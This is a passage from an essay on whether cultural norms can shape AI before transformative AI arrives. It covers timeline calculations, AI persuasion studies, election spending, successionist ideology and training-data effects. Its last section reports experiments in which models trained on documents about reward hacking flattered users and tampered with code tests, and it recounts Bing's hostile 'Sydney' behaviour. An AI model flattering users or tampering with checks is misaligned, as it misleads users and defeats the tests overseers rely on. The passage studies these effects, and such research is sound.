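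Both sides agree that people and institutions adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI's effects on society, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to advance quickly anyway. Much depends on how far AI can do research without people. Patel reports that by August Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan replies that handing over tasks is not the same as automating research, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. He adds that programmers still have jobs although AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But Narayanan makes an exception for AI that improves itself without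 people, and METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic.

The example of electricity may also be misleading, because AI might help people reorganise their work around it, while electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander allows for this by forecasting ability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of office and other knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years of becoming able to. By comparison, the personal computer took about twenty years to spread through most jobs.

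Slow adoption seems likely in hospitals and schools, where mistakes can do serious harm and the rules are strict. That gives culture more time to influence how doctors and teachers use AI, but no extra time to prevent harm that starts in an AI laboratory. A dangerous model could be stolen, for example, before most hospitals had bought any AI systems.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI arrives by 2030 with 20% probability, by 2040 with 50% and by 2060 with 80%, with the probability spread evenly over the years between those dates. If people start changing a norm in 2026 and need 15 years, they finish in 2041. The probability that AI has arrived by then is 50% plus 1.5% for the year after 2040, or 51.5%, so the norm changes first with a probability of 48.5%. That probability would be 77% if the change took 5 years and 26% if it took 30.

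On the same assumptions, the quickest change in the table, at 18 years, would have a 44% chance of coming before transformative AI, and the slowest would have at most a 20% chance.

The answer depends heavily on the forecast. Interpolating evenly between the panel's figures for AGI, as before, gives a 15-year change about a 76% chance of coming in time and a 30-year change about 52%. If Patel is right and the economy follows quickly, even a 5-year change would probably come too late.

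All these figures assume that the norm change succeeds if it has enough time. If only half of such attempts ever succeed, the 48.5% falls to about 24%. The calculation also treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline, but the real deadline is when no one can practically reverse the transition. That could come years later if adoption is slow, or earlier if a laboratory loses control of a system.

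### Can culture gain time?

A norm may do some good long before it is fully established. In 1988 Jay Winsten of Harvard's School of Public Health began asking Hollywood studios and television networks to mention the "designated driver", who stays sober to drive the others home. Over four seasons, more than 160 prime-time programmes did so. In a 1991 poll, about half of Americans under thirty said they had been a designated driver. Deaths from drunk driving were already falling, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving had been campaigning since 1980, so the programmes can't account for the whole decline. But a small group had deliberately spread a new custom within about three years, much faster than any change in the table.

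Under the custom, only the driver had to stay sober, and each group that adopted it was safer whatever other groups did. A norm of telling patients when a machine has read their scans could spread in the same way, one hospital at a time. Partial change helps less where restraint works only if nearly everyone joins in. If half of the leading AI companies refused to build a dangerous system and the other half built it, the public would still face the danger. In the calculation, a change that takes 30 years would have a 48.5% chance of getting halfway before transformative AI arrives. Getting halfway might bring half of the benefit in the hospitals but almost none among the companies.

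Shocks can also speed up changes in norms, as the pandemic did with the handshake. If there were a 50% chance that a shock would shorten a 30-year change to 5 years in total, the chance of the change finishing in time would rise from 26% to about 51%.

A shock doesn't determine how people respond. France, for example, kept its reactors after Fukushima. Years of slow cultural change might still have a sudden effect if they make people readier to respond to a disaster, but the disaster might do irreversible damage. The AI incidents of 2026 worried people without doing much lasting harm, but nobody can ensure that the next one will be as mild. A government might also respond to a shock by deciding that it needs more powerful AI for its own defence.

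A pause or delay would be the most direct way to gain time. If every arrival date in the calculation were ten years later, the probability that a 15-year change finished before transformative AI arrived would rise from 48.5% to 77%, and for a 30-year change from 26% to 41%. A two-year delay would raise these probabilities only to 53% and 29%.

A long delay would need good security, agreement among rival companies and probably agreement among rival governments. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants to pause progress in the methods behind the most advanced AI until companies can make it safe. He fears that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, someone might steal it or the techniques behind it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Another difficulty, raised in his debate with Kokotajlo,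 is that people "still won't understand what's at stake". People learn about a technology partly by using it and seeing it go wrong, so a pause might also slow the growth of norms, though they still have a great deal to learn from the models they already use.

Slow cultural change can't produce such a delay soon enough to benefit from it. In the illustration, the chance that AI arrives within four years is already 20%. Most Americans want slower development, but officials, clubs and protesters have to turn that wish into a treaty or a law. Novelists and film-makers who expect their influence to take a generation therefore depend on those groups to delay AI for that long.

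## Whether AI will reshape the culture meant to steer it

AI is changing the culture that slowly shapes people's attitudes to it. It already helps write, recommend and discuss much of what people read. The fifth premise is that culture stays independent of AI and its makers. If that premise is false, the new norms may suit the technology they ought to restrain.

### How people could lose their culture

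*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any machine seizing power.

The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas, customs and songs have always needed people to carry them. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but usually died out if they ruined the people who held them. For example, the Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex and so depended on converts and adopted children. Their numbers fell from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. A chatbot, however, can repeat an idea whether or not the people who live by it thrive.

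Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of cultural production because it is cheap, adapts to each customer and offers patience and affection that people often can't get from one another. Once most people's entertainment and conversation involve AI, anyone who abstains will miss out. AI systems also learn from text that other AI systems wrote, which favours ideas that are easy for machines to copy. Culture would also change faster, leaving people less time to learn to resist a new kind of propaganda.

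Economic power speeds this up. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit persuading the public and the state to accept the change, as tobacco companies did for decades through advertising and lobbying. Acceptance leads to more use of AI, and so to more profit to spend on persuasion. A government could try to protect people by deciding what AI may show them, but this would give it power over their beliefs, perhaps at a time when it depended on taxes from AI companies and no longer needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues support norms that favour human control, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the temptation to evade them grows with the profit they prevent.

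Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little power over the states they live in.

All of this is reasoning about incentives, with few measurements. Researchers have since measured some of the steps.

### Out-argued by a machine

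AI now changes people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do in written conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue about British policy with members of the public. They chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, the debaters moved people's agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while AI models moved it by about 13.

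The models probably won because they wrote more. A debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas a model produced nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell its true claims from its false ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 13 points to about 2. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the effect of a single conversation is weak evidence of the effect of hearing the same view for years.

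Changing opinions in this way does not create a norm, because people who talk alone with a machine learn nothing about what their neighbours think. But AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked to British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so campaigners might use AI to turn sympathisers into volunteers. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have the conversations.

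If AI became a normal tool of politics, its makers would gain influence even if every campaign could buy the same models. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the makers could decide which positions a model will argue for.

People can learn to resist AI persuasion to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants in which a short warning that AI can persuade people made it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers led people to suspect a chatbot of political bias. Those people found it less convincing and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Labelling a message as machine-written, without any further warning, has not made it less persuasive. People may need a reason to distrust the motives behind a message,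 and a company that sells chatbots is unlikely to give them one.

### Words and tastes

AI's influence on language is easier to trace than its influence on values, because researchers can count words. ChatGPT overuses some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which these words abruptly became more common after ChatGPT came out. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, so *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) concentrates on unscripted podcasts. According to *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), there is evidence that the words ChatGPT overuses most have risen disproportionately in spontaneous speech too.

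The frequent use of "delve" in AI writing seems to come from a stage of training in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. People have picked up the word, so decisions inside a few companies have changed how strangers talk, without anyone intending it. But people can pick up a word without changing their minds about anything, and it is not yet clear that AI is making human speech less varied.

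The evidence on taste is thinner. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers couldn't tell AI-written poems from those of famous poets and rated the AI poems higher on average. Readers gave poems lower ratings when told that a machine had written them. AI can evidently satisfy existing tastes, but the results don't show that it has changed them. The lower ratings suggest that prejudice against machine-made art has some effect on readers' judgments, as long as they know what they are reading.

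### Money in the midterms

American politics is the best test of whether AI companies' wealth can buy acceptance. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation of AI, is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the network planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. It was trying to elect friendly politicians, which did not require voters to like the technology.

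Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The attack initially helped him by making him better known, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 after the network spent about $8 million against him. But money alone can't explain his defeat, because Public First, a group that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million to support him.

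Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. This is a small but clear case of disapproval within a company changing how a powerful person used his money.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The two success rates aren't comparable, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Leading the Future also lost more than $4 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, a Republican stronghold. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so the results did not simply reflect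 voters' views on AI.

Some candidates the network helps elect may still go against its donors. It helped Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state rules that the donors oppose. But most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so the industry can block regulation with 41 allies there.

So far, there is good evidence that AI money goes into politics, some evidence that it influences who gets elected, and little evidence that it has made the public more accepting of AI. Public opinion of AI worsened during the campaign, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Some of the opposition's money also came from the industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million Public First had raised by then. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules, but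 a movement that relies on its money will find it harder to demand rules that Anthropic opposes.

### Learning to welcome replacement

People could also come to accept AI through an ideology that no company paid for. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, predicts that ideologies welcoming humanity's replacement by AI will spread because they relieve distress, whether or not they are true.

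Suppose an engineer believes that machines much more capable than people would probably escape human control, but builds them for a living. She also wants to think of herself as a good person. She could resign, decide that the risk is small, or tell herself that careful people like her should build them first. Or she could conclude that AI deserves to inherit the world, which would let her see her work as helping history progress rather than endangering humanity.

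Kulveit thinks other people feel milder versions of this conflict, such as grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and a wish to be on the winning side. Ideas that could form a comforting ideology already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our "mind children". Others say that people are only cruel apes, that preferring one's own species is a prejudice like racism, or that nobody can stop AI. Kulveit expects people to recombine such ideas until one combination becomes popular. Chatbots might help spread it, because those that claim to be conscious can win their users' sympathy and protection.

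This is a plausible account of why such beliefs appeal to some people, but it is weak support for a forecast. Kulveit concedes that other ways of relieving the conflict are more common. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, so the idea predates today's distress, though that distress may make it more popular. Almost any belief about AI also comforts somebody; campaigners against AI, for example, can see themselves as heroes too. When AI alarmed the public in the summer of 2026, the visible reaction was mostly opposition.

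Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development. Ordinary polls barely reach them, so asking engineers the same questions every year would be a better test. Even a rare belief could matter if the people who held it ran the AI laboratories.

The remedies in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* are themselves cultural. Kulveit hopes that people who know why a belief feels comforting will examine it more carefully. He also wants a case for humanity that doesn't depend on AI being stupid, because a case that did would fail as AI improved. A novelist may make this case better than a philosopher, because much of what people value in human life is hard to put into an argument.

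### Will people resist?

Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, with AI's influence leading to more influence while people remain passive. He thinks these accounts leave out conflict and the ability of groups to notice what is happening and organise against it.

Jedlička also thinks expectations can change events. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction can also defeat itself, as when people who expect to lose control to AI act in time to keep it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern it. This could happen before the technology exists. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or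 freedom to it. The conflict might end in restrictions or revolution, or a government might crush the opposition and emerge stronger.

His historical cases, which he offers as aids to thinking rather than proof, support only part of this. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people often resist when machines threaten their living, but they were reacting to machines already in use, which eventually spread. The printing press helped spread the Reformation, and perhaps contributed to the wars that followed, but people fought over religion and did not give up printing. Marxism is a better example, because predicting class conflict helped Marxists recruit people who then took part in it. Yet when Marxists took power in Russia, they copied American factories.

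Some cases described earlier fit his argument better. Biologists postponed experiments before Asilomar, and European governments stopped approving GM crops, because they feared harms that had not yet occurred. Those expectations redirected both technologies, though without an upheaval and with much less at stake. Expectations can also speed up a technology. Investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI largely because of what they expect it to do, and Jedlička's definition covers a boom as well as a revolt.

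Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance, but they do explain why such resistance might stop working. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies and uses machines as police has less to fear from strikes, and its police won't refuse orders. Both positions can hold if people can resist effectively now but not later. AI companies still need their staff, and governments need workers and soldiers. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donation had influence because the company could not easily replace them.

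### When cultural change goes wrong

People who set out to change a culture may also make it much worse. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, urging young Chinese to attack old ideas, customs and habits. Red Guards humiliated and beat teachers and officials, and people denounced friends and relatives to prove their loyalty. Most historians' estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to two million. The Cultural Revolution ended only after Mao died in 1976.

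A contributor to *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), an online discussion about AI safety, had a father who had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and warned of another. The contributor once thought the idea of one in the West was absurd but had come to take it seriously. This undermined the hope that, if the world could agree to delay very powerful AI, perhaps for centuries, people could use the time to work out what they valued. Values seemed to change less through careful thought than through people competing to display virtue, and nobody could predict which virtues would win. A society caught up in such a contest might abandon the delay and build an AI to impose its values for ever.

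Another contributor replied that moral change is fairly predictable, since societies tend to reject slavery and open racism as they grow richer, and that episodes like Mao's pass. The first contributor answered that a good long-term trend doesn't help if a single episode during the delay is enough to ruin it. The second found this plausible but doubted humanity would ever attempt such a long delay.

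The worry is mainly an argument against very long delays. If the risk of such an episode were, say, 1% a year, it would be about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. The ten-year delay considered in the previous section might well be worth a 10% risk.

Mao's campaign was not slow cultural change either, because he had a ruling party, an army and named enemies. But it shows how far people may go to hide their views when they gain from showing conviction and suffer for showing doubt. AI could make this worse by reading everything people write to one another, and it could keep doing so long after human enforcers like the Red Guards would tire.

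### Stories that machines read

Writers may also be able to influence AI without first changing the public's views. Companies train language models on text that includes novels, news and arguments about AI, and a model may learn from it how an AI is likely to behave.

An early sign was the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes called itself "Sydney" and could become moody, defensive and even hostile. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these accounts became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama might have imitated a hostile chatbot even without those accounts in its training data, so controlled experiments are better evidence.

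In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on invented documents about reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating at a task. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on documents claiming that Claude often cheats flattered users more and occasionally tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Documents claiming that Claude never cheats did not have this effect. Further training, similar to what companies use for their products, removed the worst behaviour but left subtler effects.

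A year later Cameron Tice and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Training the models afterwards to be helpful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

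A frightening film about AI could therefore warn its audience but also give later models a bad example through its script and reviews. That is a poor reason to stop writing such stories, because the experiments used large amounts of text made for the purpose. A 100,000-word novel would be one hundred-millionth of a ten-trillion-word training set, although a famous one would also lead to reviews, summaries and imitations.

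The companies also choose the training data. They can leave a novel out, or have an AI write millions of pages about well-behaved machines. Changing the stories in the training data influences models much faster than waiting for public norms to change, but the companies decide which stories to include. They have good reason to include ones in which an AI is honest and obeys the law, and much less reason to include ones that would teach a model to advise customers to use it less.
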